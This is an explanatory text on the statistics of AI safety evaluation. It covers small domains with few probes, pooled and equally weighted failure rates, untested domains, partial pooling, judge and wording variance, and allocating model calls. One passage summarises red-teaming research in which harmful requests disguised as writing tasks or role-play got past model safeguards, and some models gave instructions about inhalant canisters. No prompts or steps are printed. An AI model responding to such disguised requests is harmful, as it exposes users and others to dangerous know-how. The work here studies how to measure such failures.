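Suppose a model fails 2% of the time in each of ten domains, five tested with 20 probes each and five with 400. A domain with 20 probes has a 67% chance of showing no failures, compared with about 0.03% for one with 400. But a single failure gives a small domain an observed failure rate of 5%. A large domain would need 20 failures to reach that rate, and it has only eight on average. In about 86% of such tests, small domains therefore have both the lowest and the highest observed failure rates, although the model is equally safe in all ten.

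*The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) collects examples of this mistake. The US counties with the lowest rates of kidney cancer are mostly rural, and so are the counties with the highest. A single cancer death moves a county of 100 people from among the lowest rates to among the highest. Wainer and a colleague also examined reading scores at 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. The smallest 3% of schools made up 12% of the 50 best performers and 18% of the 50 worst. Supporters of small schools had pointed to how many were among the best, and the Gates Foundation and others paid to split large schools into smaller ones. The foundation began to move away from that policy in 2005.

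Gelman and Price (1999), in *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading*, measured the effect with simulated cancer rates unrelated to county population. The average US county had about 80,000 people, but the 10% of counties with the highest observed rates averaged 16,000.

A model's perfect score in one domain of a safety report can be due to chance, especially when the domain has few probes. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) tested each model in ten domains, and 12 of the 20 models had a perfect score in at least one. The paper takes this as a sign that strong performance is feasible for clearly specified risks. That may be right, but each model had ten chances to get a perfect score. If a model failed 5% of the time in all ten domains and each domain had only 20 probes, it would have about a 99% chance of a perfect score in at least one.

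Sorting the domains differently doesn't remove the problem. If the evaluator sorts them by upper bound, the least tested domains come first, which is a sensible order for further testing but doesn't rank the domains by danger. Sorting by statistical significance favours domains with many prompts, because with enough data even a tiny difference from the average is significant.

### Overall rates that depend on the number of probes

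The simplest overall rate divides all failures by all probes, so each domain's weight is its share of the probes. If a suite has 900 probes in a domain with a 1% failure rate and 100 in a domain with a 20% rate, the pooled rate is

(900 × 1% + 100 × 20%)/1,000 = 2.9%

With equal weights, the overall rate is 10.5%. The pooled rate also looks more reliable, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points against 2.0 for the equally weighted rate, but only because it gives little weight to the domain with few probes, which has most of the failures.

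If the evaluator adds another 1,000 probes to the safe domain, the pooled rate drops from 2.9% to about 2.0%, even though the model hasn't changed. Pooling can also reverse a comparison between two models tested on different mixes of domains, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose a second model fails half as often in both domains, at 0.5% and 10%, but has 500 probes in each. Its pooled rate is 5.25%, so it looks almost twice as bad as the first model.

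*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, correctly answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the questions gives a score of about 78%, while averaging the two domain scores gives about 66%.

Evaluators of safety tools have adopted explicit rules for handling uneven coverage. *RePolicy* (2026) tests software that detects unsafe behaviour by AI agents, using six benchmarks of 289 to 2,653 examples each. Each benchmark counts for one sixth of the main score, and the evaluation program records a pooled score separately. *Gate AI* (2026), a security benchmark, reports both equally weighted and pooled averages and treats a large gap between them as a reason to examine the individual sources.

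Equal weights aren't neutral either, because the overall failure rate then depends on how the evaluator divides the domains. If the evaluator splits the dangerous domain above into three, each with a 20% failure rate, the equally weighted rate rises from 10.5% to about 15%. Weights based on real-world use avoid this, but they require data on how often people make each kind of request.

### Domains with no probes

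Suppose a policy lists ten domains, and the suite has 100 probes in each of eight and none in the other two. The model fails 1% of the time in the eight tested domains and 20% of the time in the other two. Its average failure rate over all ten is 4.8%, but the rate measured by the suite will be about 1%. Even an evaluator who knew the eight rates exactly could conclude only that the average over all ten lies between 0.8% and 20.8%, because the two untested rates could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

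Readers can easily overlook a missing domain. In a radon survey that Gelman and Price use as an example, three of 277 counties had no measured homes. Counties without data appear as blank areas on a map, but a table of test results that lists only the tested domains doesn't show which ones are missing. Real suites do have such gaps. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the 84 harm categories in its own suite had no counterpart in any of four public suites.

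The way software handles undefined scores can also hide a gap. A domain with no probes has a failure rate of zero divided by zero, which is undefined. *Gate AI* leaves out datasets with undefined scores when it averages across datasets. *RePolicy* sets an undefined score to zero, the worst score a detector can get. The same rule would give an untested domain a perfect result if it were applied to failure rates.

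A domain can also lose probes during the test. If a provider's filter blocks weapons prompts before they reach the model, or the judge refuses to score the responses, a domain with hundreds of planned probes may have hardly any in the results. Evaluations should therefore report the number of scored responses in each domain.

### Many probes of one kind

A domain can have hundreds of prompts and still represent only one way of asking. Li and colleagues gave 11 models two sets of harmful prompts. The first had 2,401 prompts, which were either direct requests or used standard templates for evading a model's safeguards. The second had 1,088, made by hiding direct requests from the first set inside complicated writing tasks. The models' rates of unsafe responses ranged from 2% to 33% on the first set, but eight of the 11 exceeded 40% on the second.

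One of the disguised prompts asked the model to play a warm, humorous man who answers every question about canisters of gas that people inhale as a drug. Of seven models whose results the paper describes, four gave unsafe answers, and three of those included steps for making the canisters. These rates show that a low rate on direct requests is weak evidence about disguised ones. They don't estimate failures in everyday use, because the models ran without the filters a company might add and the researchers made the second set deliberately difficult. The models were also generally less safe in Chinese and in conversations with several turns, which a suite of single English questions would miss.

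Test settings can also be too narrow. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes a broad test with three responses per prompt at temperature zero, where a model nearly always picks its most likely next word. All the models scored well, and several had no failures on a large majority of prompts. However, sampling identical prompts repeatedly produced some failures.

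Adding more prompts of a kind already tested doesn't correct for the kinds left out. Suppose a model fails on 1% of direct requests and 40% of disguised ones, and disguised requests make up 30% of the population the evaluator wants to describe. The true failure rate is 12.7%. A test with 400 direct requests and four failures gives an estimate of 1%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 0.4% to 2.5%. With 4,000 direct requests and 40 failures, the interval narrows to between 0.7% and 1.4%, but the estimate is still 1%, less than a tenth of the true rate.

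The total error of an estimate combines both kinds of error:

mean squared error = standard error² + bias²

The table applies this distinction to the examples so far. For the pooled rate, the target is the equally weighted average.

| Example | Bias | Standard error | Standard error with ten times as many similar probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 probes in a domain with a 2% rate | 0 | 3.1 points | 1.0 points |
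| Pooled rate from 900 and 100 probes | −7.6 points | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| Two of ten domains missing | −3.8 points | 0.4 points | 0.1 points |
| 400 direct requests only | −11.7 points | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |

The evaluator can remove the bias in the pooled rate by reweighting the existing results. Covering missing domains and kinds of prompt requires new probes, and a few dozen that fill these gaps can be more useful than thousands of the old kind.

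### Partial pooling

Partial pooling reduces the random error in estimates for domains with few probes, without any new probes. If nine domains have failure rates between 2% and 8%, a tenth domain with no failures in 20 probes probably has a true rate above zero. Partial pooling moves its estimate towards the average of the others, and moves it further when the domain has fewer probes.

The *beta-binomial* model does this in two steps. It assumes that each domain's true failure rate comes from a shared Beta(a, b) distribution, and that the number of failures then follows the usual binomial distribution. If a domain has k failures in n probes, its estimated rate is

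(a + k)/(a + b + n)

The shared Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution has the same effect as adding *a* + *b* imaginary probes to each domain, *a* of them failures. For example, Beta(2, 38) has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points, and is equivalent to 40 probes.

| Failures and probes | Observed rate | Partially pooled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in 20 | 0% | 3.3% |
| 1 in 20 | 5% | 5.0% |
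| 4 in 20 | 20% | 10.0% |
| 8 in 400 | 2% | 2.3% |
| 80 in 400 | 20% | 18.6% |

The 95% upper bound for the clean domain also falls, from 13.9% by the exact method to 7.8%. This reduction depends on assuming that the domain resembles the others.

The analyst can estimate a and b from all the domains' results. If those results differ by no more than chance would explain, a + b will be large and each domain's estimated failure rate will move most of the way to the average. That would largely correct the misleading ranking of the ten domains that all fail 2% of the time. With only four or five domains, however, the data provide little information about how much the true rates differ, so the analyst's assumptions matter more.

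*Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) takes the average from public test results and fixes a + b at 2, so that even a few observations can outweigh that average. With an average of 5%, a domain with no failures in 20 probes would get an estimate of 0.5%, compared with 3.3% in the table. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) combined results from each subgroup with predictions from a regression. The combined estimates were consistently more precise than either alone and agreed with the direct estimates when subgroups were large.

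#### HiBayES

HiBayES extends partial pooling to several levels. Responses are grouped by question, questions by subdomain and subdomains by domain, and estimates at each level can draw on information from the level above. The software estimates all the rates and their uncertainty together, using the *logit* (the logarithm of the odds) of each rate. In the example with coding and reasoning questions, the domain estimates hardly changed because both samples were large. The overall estimate was halfway between the two domain estimates, with an interval wide enough to cover both.

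Luettgau and colleagues recommend the method for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where they consider conventional tests unreliable. Their low-data example uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten attempts per task. On most tasks, the models succeeded either every time or never. A beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, predicted the data better than an ordinary binomial model. This is good evidence that evaluators should allow for differences between tasks.

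The example from Luettgau and colleagues is weaker evidence for the claim about fewer than 20 data points, because it has only ten attempts per task but 11,650 observations in all. They also don't compare estimates from small samples with known true rates, so the example can't show how accurate the method would be for a safety domain with 15 probes.

The starting assumptions could matter a lot in such a domain. In the published example with coding and reasoning questions, the standard deviation between domains is assumed to be probably below 0.2 on the logit scale, although enough data can push the estimate higher. Suppose the average failure rate is 5% and a small domain has four failures in 20 probes. The estimated failure rate for this domain would be about 5.1% if the standard deviation between domains stayed at 0.1, and about 14% if it were 1. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking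 what the assumptions imply before using the data, and a check like this one would reveal the problem.

Their equivalence rule also needs care when sample sizes differ, because it treats two models as equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. Eight failures in 400 probes give a Wilson interval of 1.0% to 3.9%, and one failure in 20 gives 0.9% to 23.6%. The rule would call these models equivalent, but the second could be failing ten times as often. Its interval contains the first model's mainly because it is based on only 20 probes.

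### When pooling hides a dangerous domain

Partial pooling can hide a dangerous domain even if it has some probes of its own. With the Beta(2, 38) distribution, a domain with a true failure rate of 20% and only 20 probes gets an estimate of 10% on average. In the simulated cancer data from Gelman and Price, pooling reversed the earlier error. The counties with the highest pooled rates had an average population of 190,000, compared with 16,000 for the counties with the highest observed rates, even though the statistical model was exactly right. Small counties with high rates disappeared from the top of the list because they had too little data to distinguish them from the average.

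The problem is worse when small groups really are more dangerous. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, published hospital death rates using a model that pulled small hospitals' rates towards the national average. *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship* (Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2010) examined 208,157 heart attack patients in 3,629 hospitals and concluded that the model understated how much worse hospitals with few patients typically perform. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (2015) notes that the model predicts an average death rate for any hospital with little data, and questions whether its result that small hospitals are close to average is a discovery or an assumption.

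A safety suite could have the same problem. Specialist domains are expensive to test, so they may have few probes, and developers may also have done less safety training on them. The number of probes would then be related to the failure rate, which the simple beta-binomial model doesn't allow for.

One remedy is to publish the unpooled results next to the pooled ones. For four failures in 20 probes, the pooled estimate is 10%, but the exact 95% upper bound from the domain's own data is 40%. Readers who see both figures know the domain may be much worse than average. *Development and validation of risk-adjusted quality indicators for the long-term outcome*, a study of hospital sepsis care in Germany, likewise gives death rates with and without shrinkage.

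Another remedy is to pull each domain's estimate towards the average for similar domains instead of the overall average. The papers on hospitals recommend taking account of the number of patients. In a safety suite, the predictor could be whether a domain needs specialist knowledge, or how the model performed on an earlier test. If specialist domains have an average failure rate of 15%, and the shared distribution still counts for 40 probes, a specialist domain with four failures in 20 gets an estimate of 16.7% instead of 10%. One with no failures in 20 gets 10% instead of 3.3%. The evaluator needs several domains of each type to estimate these averages.

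*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) applies this approach to AI testing with the Fay–Herriot model, a survey method that combines each domain's result with a prediction based on the domain's characteristics. The paper also stresses checking how much smoothing a model should apply. One simple check is to draw 20 probes from each large domain, pool the results and compare the estimates with those from all 400 probes. This can reveal excessive smoothing, but it can't show that small domains behave like large ones.

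The evaluator can avoid pooling for the most severe harms. A domain such as weapons then needs enough probes to support a conclusion by itself, and good results in medical or legal advice can't improve its estimate. Partial pooling remains useful for the many ordinary domains where a moderate error does little damage.

### Reporting uneven coverage

Most of these problems are easy to see if a report gives the number of scored probes, the number of failures and an interval for every domain on the evaluator's list. The table shows a made-up report with Wilson intervals.

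| Domain | Failures and probes | Kinds of prompt | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 80 in 400 | Direct, disguised, several turns | 16.4% to 24.2% | Failures found |
| Legal advice | 1 in 20 | Direct, disguised | 0.9% to 23.6% | Failure found, rate uncertain |
| Self-harm | 0 in 20 | Direct | 0% to 16.1% | No failures in 20 probes |
| Fraud | 4 in 400 | Direct | 0.4% to 2.5% | Failures found, direct requests only |
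| Weapons | None | None | None | Not assessed |

A report also needs to state which domains any overall rate covers and how it weights them. Here, the four tested domains average a 6.5% failure rate with equal weights and 10.1% with pooling, and neither figure includes weapons. If the evaluator uses partial pooling, the report should also state which group the evaluator moved each estimate towards and the amount of smoothing.

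Readers may compare the percentages alone even when intervals are shown. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) raises the question of whether people would still ignore well-calibrated uncertainty when making decisions, but does not test it. A short verdict in words, like those in the last column of the table, makes the uncertainty harder to miss.

"No failures" and "not assessed" need to stay separate wherever the results are used, including summaries, charts and release decisions, because a blank or a zero can stand for either. If a release rule requires a failure rate below 2% in every domain, the weapons domain hasn't met it. Neither has self-harm, because 20 probes without a failure are far too few to show that the rate is below 2%.

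## Experiments on where extra model calls reduce error most

An evaluator with money for more model calls can run new probes, collect more responses to the existing ones, or have more judges score the responses. Suppose a suite has N probes and the evaluator samples M responses to each. The variance of the measured failure rate is

V_between/N + V_within/(NM)

Here V_between is the variance between the probes' true failure rates, and V_within is the average variance of responses to a single probe. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, derive this formula for a measure of the distance between two models, but the algebra is the same for a failure rate. If the budget allows T responses in all, N equals T/M and the variance becomes

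(M × V_between + V_within)/T

Raising M increases the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so one response per probe is best if new probes are free and independent. The value of M makes no difference only when every probe has the same failure rate, because V_between is then zero.

The table applies the formula to the model that fails half the time on a fifth of the measles probes and never on the rest. V_between is 0.04, V_within is 0.05 and the budget is 1,000 responses.

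| Probes | Responses to each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.9 points |
| 500 | 2 | 1.1 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1.6 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2.1 points |
| 20 | 50 | 4.5 points |

### When repeats are worth their cost

Repeats are worthwhile when a new probe costs much more than another response, but after the first few they add little. With 100 measles probes, collecting five responses per probe instead of one lowers the standard error from 3.0 to 2.2 points, and collecting 50 lowers it only to 2.0. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a similar result by Žatuchin, in which using 20 repeats instead of one raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. It also cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues that used GPT-4, an older model, as a judge. At the same cost, agreement was 60.9% with six repeated samples and 62.5% with three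 samples and varied answer positions.

Repeats are also the only option when the evaluator has used every probe in a fixed set and can't write more. They can remove all the error from a claim about that set, but a claim about a wider population will still have error from the choice of probes.

An evaluator may instead want the failure rate of each prompt, for example to find requests that a model refuses most of the time but not always. One response per prompt can't measure that rate, and ten leave a standard error of 16 percentage points when the true rate is 50%. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes a method that collects more responses to the prompts whose failure rates are most uncertain. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the method had sampled only 51% of the prompts after an average of two responses per prompt, so its estimates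 for the rest depended entirely on the starting assumptions. After an average of four, it had sampled every prompt.

Finally, an evaluator needs some repeats, because one response per probe isn't enough to separate V_between from V_within. With two responses per probe, the evaluator has to subtract V_within/2 from the variance of the observed rates to estimate V_between. Without that correction, the estimate in the measles example would be 0.065 instead of 0.04.

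Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, measured this inflation in models that choose the better of two answers. As a control, they gave a Qwen model the same instructions under different labels, so the true effect of wording was zero. With two calls per condition, the uncorrected estimate of the effect was 0.041 and the corrected estimate was −0.005. When they compared two judges with six wordings and four calls each, the correction changed which judge appeared more sensitive to wording.

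Setting the temperature to zero makes repeats nearly unnecessary, but it can make the choice of wording more important. When Feng and colleagues lowered Qwen's temperature from 1 to 0, the variation between repeated calls fell from 0.354 to 0.006, while the variation between wordings rose from 0.011 to 0.054. A model that alternates between two verdicts at a high temperature gives mostly one of them at a low temperature, and the wording can determine which. An evaluator who tests only one wording at temperature zero would get nearly identical results on every repeat and miss the variation between wordings.

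### Total evaluation error

The formula with N and M treats each score as correct. In most behavioural suites, a language model judges the responses, and its verdicts depend on which model it is and how the evaluator words its instructions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adds these sources of variation to the error of the average. He calls the result *total evaluation error*. Leaving out temperature and some smaller terms, the variance is roughly

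σ²_item/N + σ²_wording/V + σ²_judge/J + σ²_item×judge/(NJ) + σ²_rest/(NVJR)

- N is the number of items, V the number of wordings, J the number of judges and R the number of repeats of each combination.
- σ²_item is the variance between items.
- σ²_wording measures how far a change of wording moves the scores of all items together.
- σ²_judge measures how much stricter some judges are than others overall.
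- σ²_item×judge measures disagreement between judges about particular items.
- σ²_rest covers everything else, including random variation between repeated calls.

Adding items reduces every term that contains N, but not the second and third terms. Suppose the overall failure rates measured with different judges have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. An evaluator who uses one judge then has a standard error of at least 2 points, even with a million items. Averaging over three judges lowers that minimum to 1.2 points.

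An interval that leaves out those two terms therefore becomes less reliable as the suite grows. Messing tested this on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Intervals from one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons. With 2,000, they contained the average over all the judges and wordings only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed them without moving them closer to that average.

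Intervals based only on repeated runs leave out even more of the variation. The published intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for AI agents, include only the variation between reruns. These intervals don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between the programs that run the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

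To use the formula, an evaluator runs a small pilot in which every judge scores every item under every wording, and estimates the variances from the results. The evaluator then puts other values of N, V, J and R into the formula to calculate the expected error of designs that nobody has run. Statisticians call this second step a *decision study*.

#### The AILuminate pilot

Messing ran such a pilot on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, which funded his work. He used 36 of its public prompts, three from each of 12 harm categories such as self-harm and violent crime. GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat v3.1 each answered every prompt. He dropped three refusals and counted each of the remaining 141 prompt-response pairs as one item.

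Three judge models then classified every item as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the instructions, three temperatures and eight repeats. This took 50,760 calls and cost about $12. The responses stayed the same, so only the judges' instructions and temperatures varied, not those of the models under test.

Disagreement between judges about particular items made up about 44% of the total variance, while wording and temperature each contributed less than 5%. The judges were unanimous on most items, and about 94% of the verdicts were "safe". They disagreed mainly about whether a partial refusal was good enough. No single judge accounted for the disagreement, which still contributed between 33% and 45% of the variance when Messing removed each judge in turn.

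In the pilot's design, going from three judges to one would raise the variance of the overall rate by 106%, while doubling the items would lower it by 38.7%. If adding items reduced every part of the variance, doubling them would lower it by 50%, so almost a quarter of the variance comes from choices that more items can't average out.

Messing compared 360 possible designs. The table shows three of them, with judge-call prices calculated from the pilot's average of about $0.00024 per call.

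| Items | Wordings | Judges | Repeats | Judge calls | Price | Projected cut in standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 141 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 141 | $0.03 | None (starting point) |
| 141 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1,269 | $0.30 | 49% |
| 141 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 16,920 | $4.00 | A further 3% |

Beyond about 1,000 calls, additional calls reduced error very little. Without exceeding the starting budget, an evaluator could still lower the standard error by 9% by using fewer items and more judges.

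These prices cover only the scoring. The second design costs nine times as much as the first, but the difference is 27 cents, far less than an expert would charge to write one new probe. So two extra judges are a cheap improvement when models do the scoring. When specialists do it, the extra verdicts may cost more than new probes, and the decision study needs their real prices.

Adding judges also improves the estimate only if their errors partly cancel, so averaging won't correct a kind of failure that every judge misses. In another experiment, Messing compared three judges with the majority vote of nine people on 50 responses about state institutions. A single judge with one wording and one temperature agreed with the majority 76.3% of the time on average, ranging from 66% to 84% across combinations. Averaging over judges and temperatures gave 80% agreement, which was higher than the agreement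 for 73% of the single combinations.

#### The MMLU experiment

MMLU is an older multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A program can check each answer, so the evaluation needs no judge, and the researcher can compare every estimate with the true score. Messing used a pool of 200 questions and simulated three ways to spend the same budget, each 1,000 times:

- One wording and three repeats of each question.
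- One wording and no repeats, with as many questions as possible.
- A split chosen by the decision study, which used more questions until the pool ran out and then added wordings.

The third method roughly halved the typical error compared with standard testing with one wording. Its 95% intervals contained the true score at least 98% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for the other two. The first method used two thirds of its calls on repeats that hardly helped.

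Questions made up 43.4% of the variance in this experiment, and wording made up only 0.5%. Wording still mattered because the formula divides the first share by the number of questions and the second by the number of wordings. With 200 questions and one wording, questions contribute 43.4/200, or about 0.2, and wording contributes 0.5, assuming that the whole 0.5% is a shift common to all questions. With four wordings, the wording contribution falls to about 0.13. If the target is the score on the 200 questions themselves, using all of them removes the error from choosing questions, so wording accounts for a larger share of the remaining error.

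The halving of error therefore depends on the small pool of questions. The two simpler methods stopped improving once they had used all 200 questions, because they had no other way to use the remaining model calls. An evaluator who could add another 200 questions would gain less from changing the wording.

#### Why the remedies differ

The remedies differ between the two experiments because different terms of the formula were still large. MMLU has no judge, so J doesn't appear, and its pool was exhausted, so N couldn't grow. Only V and R could be increased. In AILuminate, the judges had to decide whether open-ended text was safe, and they disagreed about borderline cases. An evaluator can tell which situation applies by checking whether the scoring requires judgment and whether new probes are available.

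The measured shares can also change with small decisions in the analysis. In the MMLU data, one of the five wordings didn't ask for a letter as the answer, so the models' responses to it were often cut off, and Messing excluded it. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share of the error due to wording to 70%. In the AILuminate data, fitting the statistical model on the logit scale instead of the probability scale raised the share due to disagreement about particular items from 44% to 87%. Messing warns that the projected gains don't transfer to suites with different failure rates.

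A pilot with 36 prompts has further limits. Only eight or nine of the 141 items (about 6%) caused the disagreement. The pilot used three judges, too few to measure how much judges in general differ in strictness. If their strictness is normally distributed, a 95% interval for its standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to six times it. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the pilot couldn't separate an unusual response from an unusual prompt.

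Above all, the pilot is too small to estimate a separate rate for each category of harm. A model that gives safe answers to all three prompts in a category could still have a failure rate of up to 63%, by the exact 95% bound. Random variation between repeated verdicts seemed to be 33 times as large for sex crimes, the highest category, as for specialised advice, the lowest, but three prompts per category are too few to base an allocation on. The decision study addressed the overall rate, so an evaluator who wants a rate for each category has to put that category's own N into the formula.

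With so few items in each category, the error terms that contain N are much larger than for the overall rate. An extra judge reduces only part of that error, so new probes become more valuable. The pilot also can't show which harms are missing from the suite. Messing gives the example of a toxicity benchmark without coded hate speech, which would produce precise but incomplete estimates.

### Testing allocation rules against known answers

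Researchers can test an allocation rule on data for which they already have every result. They hide the results, reveal only those selected by the rule, and compare the resulting estimate with the value calculated from all the data. They repeat this thousands of times to measure the rule's error. Three studies from 2026 did this with versions of Neyman allocation, which samples more from groups whose scores vary more.

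#### Using a smaller model to predict where scores vary

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, wanted to estimate a model's accuracy without having experts label every answer. Their method uses a smaller, cheaper model to guess which questions will have varied results:

1. The smaller model answers every question in the pool ten times.
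2. The method sorts the questions into five groups by how much those answers differ in meaning. Questions with no disagreement form one of the groups.
3. It estimates each group's standard deviation from how often the smaller model agreed with itself, and adds a constant of 0.75.
4. It divides the labels in proportion to group size times that number, picks questions at random within each group, and reweights the results to match the whole pool.

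The constant limits how much a bad guess can distort the sampling rates. The estimated standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, so the method never samples one group at more than 1.67 times the rate of another, apart from rounding. Random selection within groups also keeps the estimate unbiased, however poor the smaller model's guesses are.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on three language benchmarks and one that uses images, running 3,000 simulations for each setting. With 70 labels, the mean squared error was up to 28% lower than with simple random sampling, which corresponds to a reduction of up to 15% in the typical error. The table shows how many labels each method needed for the same precision.

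| Benchmark | Questions in the pool | Random sampling | Approximate Neyman | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 3,000 | 200 labels | 144 labels | 28% |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 340 | 266 | 22% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 30 | 22 | 27% |
| MMBench (images) | 4,329 | 80 | 68 | 15% |

On MMLU-Redux, the method's average error was 83.7% of that from random sampling. Dividing the labels equally between the groups gave 90.9%, and the ideal split, which needs the true standard deviations, gave 82.8%. Better estimates of the standard deviations than the smaller model provided would therefore have reduced the error very little. At one budget the method appeared to beat the ideal split by 5 points, but this is probably simulation noise, so differences of a few points between methods mean little.

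Saving labels requires extra model calls. For MMLU-Redux, the smaller model has to produce 30,000 answers to save 56 labels. The extra calls are worthwhile if each label takes an expert's time, or if the evaluator can reuse the answers for many later tests, but not if a program can do the scoring. Liu and colleagues used only questions whose answers a program could extract and check. They leave open-ended responses, which most behavioural probes produce, to future work.

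The method estimated the average over the whole pool, and its five groups cut across subjects. To get a rate for each domain, an evaluator could apply the method within each one, since a domain's rate is also an average. The gain could be larger for rare failures. Suppose a domain has a 1% failure rate, and the smaller model can pick out a tenth of the probes with a failure rate of 9%, leaving 0.1% on the rest. Neyman allocation would then divide the sample almost equally between the two groups, and the variance would fall by two thirds. Nobody in these studies tested whether a smaller model can predict another model's safety failures that well.

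#### What goes wrong after a small pilot

Morikawa and colleagues compared their method, which allows for uncertainty about each group's variance, with rules that treat the pilot results as accurate. One rule uses the pilot to fix how the remaining labels are split among the groups. Another, the greedy rule, recalculates after every label and chooses the group where another label seems most useful.

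The main test with real data used CivilComments, a collection of online comments. Morikawa and colleagues trained a text classifier and divided the test comments into five equal groups by the classifier's confidence. Its error rate ranged from 31.2% in the least confident group to 2.1% in the most confident. The table gives each rule's mean squared error over 500 simulations, as a multiple of the mean squared error from the ideal Neyman split.

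| Labels | Equal division | Pilot, then fixed split | Greedy rule | TS-Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.32 | 1.79 | 0.90 |
| 400 | 1.08 | 3.29 | 6.21 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 1.21 | 15.73 | 33.60 | 1.08 |

The greedy rule fell further behind the ideal split as the number of labels grew. It never samples again from a group that had no errors in the pilot, so that group's contribution to the error stays the same while the error of the ideal split keeps shrinking. With 2,000 labels, the greedy rule assigned an average of 1,506 to the least confident group, compared with 695 for TS-Neyman and an ideal of 703.

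A slightly larger pilot solved the problem for continuous scores. In a separate simulation, the greedy rule's error was 1.7 to 3.0 times the ideal after two pilot observations per group, but within 2% of it after five. Pass-or-fail probes need much larger pilots, because even ten probes in a domain with a 2% failure rate would show no failures 82% of the time.

Equal division was always close to the ideal on CivilComments, and TS-Neyman's mean squared error was only about 7% to 14% lower than equal division's. An evaluator who can't update the split continuously therefore loses little accuracy by dividing the probes equally, and avoids the risk of a much larger error.

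Again, the target was one overall average. Morikawa and colleagues also simulated five groups with error rates from 2% to 35%, and the group with the highest rate made up only 1% of the population. The ideal split for estimating the average would give that group about 24 of 1,000 labels, so the standard error of its estimated rate would be nearly 10 percentage points. A method can therefore closely match the ideal split and still give a poor estimate for the group with the highest error rate.

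#### Dividing repeats between tasks

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, kept the tasks fixed and asked how many responses to sample for each. A task that a model passes half the time needs many more responses than one it always passes. Their method first samples every task equally in a pilot. It then estimates each task's variance by partial pooling, so that a task with only passes or only failures in the pilot doesn't get a variance of zero. It allocates the rest of the budget by the Neyman rule, with at least one new response per task.

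Shen and colleagues sampled 1,024 responses to each of 1,418 problems from each of six Qwen models, nearly nine million responses in total. The problems came from 18 small benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, and the analysis covered 107 pairings of benchmark and model. The method's variance was 12.8% lower than with equal repeats at an average of eight responses per task, and 33.6% lower at an average of 64. A version without pooling, which used the pilot counts unadjusted, lowered the variance by only 5.7% to 8.5%, even though the researchers chose its settings after seeing the results. Perfect knowledge of each task's pass rate would have lowered the variance by about 60%.

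The method also can't finish allocating responses until the pilot ends, which leaves computers idle. Shen and colleagues reduced the delay by starting responses that would probably be needed early. Their method still took less time than repeating every task equally to reach the same precision when there were 16 or more responses per task, but it took longer with eight.

Unlike the other two studies, this one measured the gains separately for each small benchmark. The method would therefore probably bring similar gains in a domain with a fixed list of probes and its own budget. If several domains shared a budget, the method would sample the fewest responses in domains where the model nearly always passed.

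The gains also apply mainly to the failure rate on the fixed set of probes. In the measles example, with 100 probes and 800 responses, collecting eight responses per probe gives that rate a standard error of 0.79 points. The best split collects one response for each of the 80 safe probes and 36 for each of the other 20, which lowers the error to 0.37 points. For the failure rate over all similar probes, the same change lowers the error only from 2.15 to 2.03 points, because most of that error comes from the choice of probes. Using the 800 responses on 800 different probes would lower it to about 1.06 points.

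### Reducing a suite to representative items

Another way to save calls is to run a new model on a small part of a suite and predict its score on the rest. An early example is tinyBenchmarks, which Maia Polo and colleagues published in 2024. These methods rely on results from earlier models, which show how the items are related. *Learning More from Less* (2026) gives a simple version of the prediction step:

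1. Run a set of earlier models on the whole suite and calculate the share of them that passed each item.
2. Choose a small subset of items and run the new model on it.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the new model's result on an item from the share of earlier models that passed it.
4. Use the regression to predict the new model's results on the whole suite.

If the items that were hard for earlier models are also hard for the new one, a few results are enough to place it on the scale. The prediction can fail if the suite's items do not represent other items of the same kind, or if the new model's weaknesses differ from those of the earlier models.

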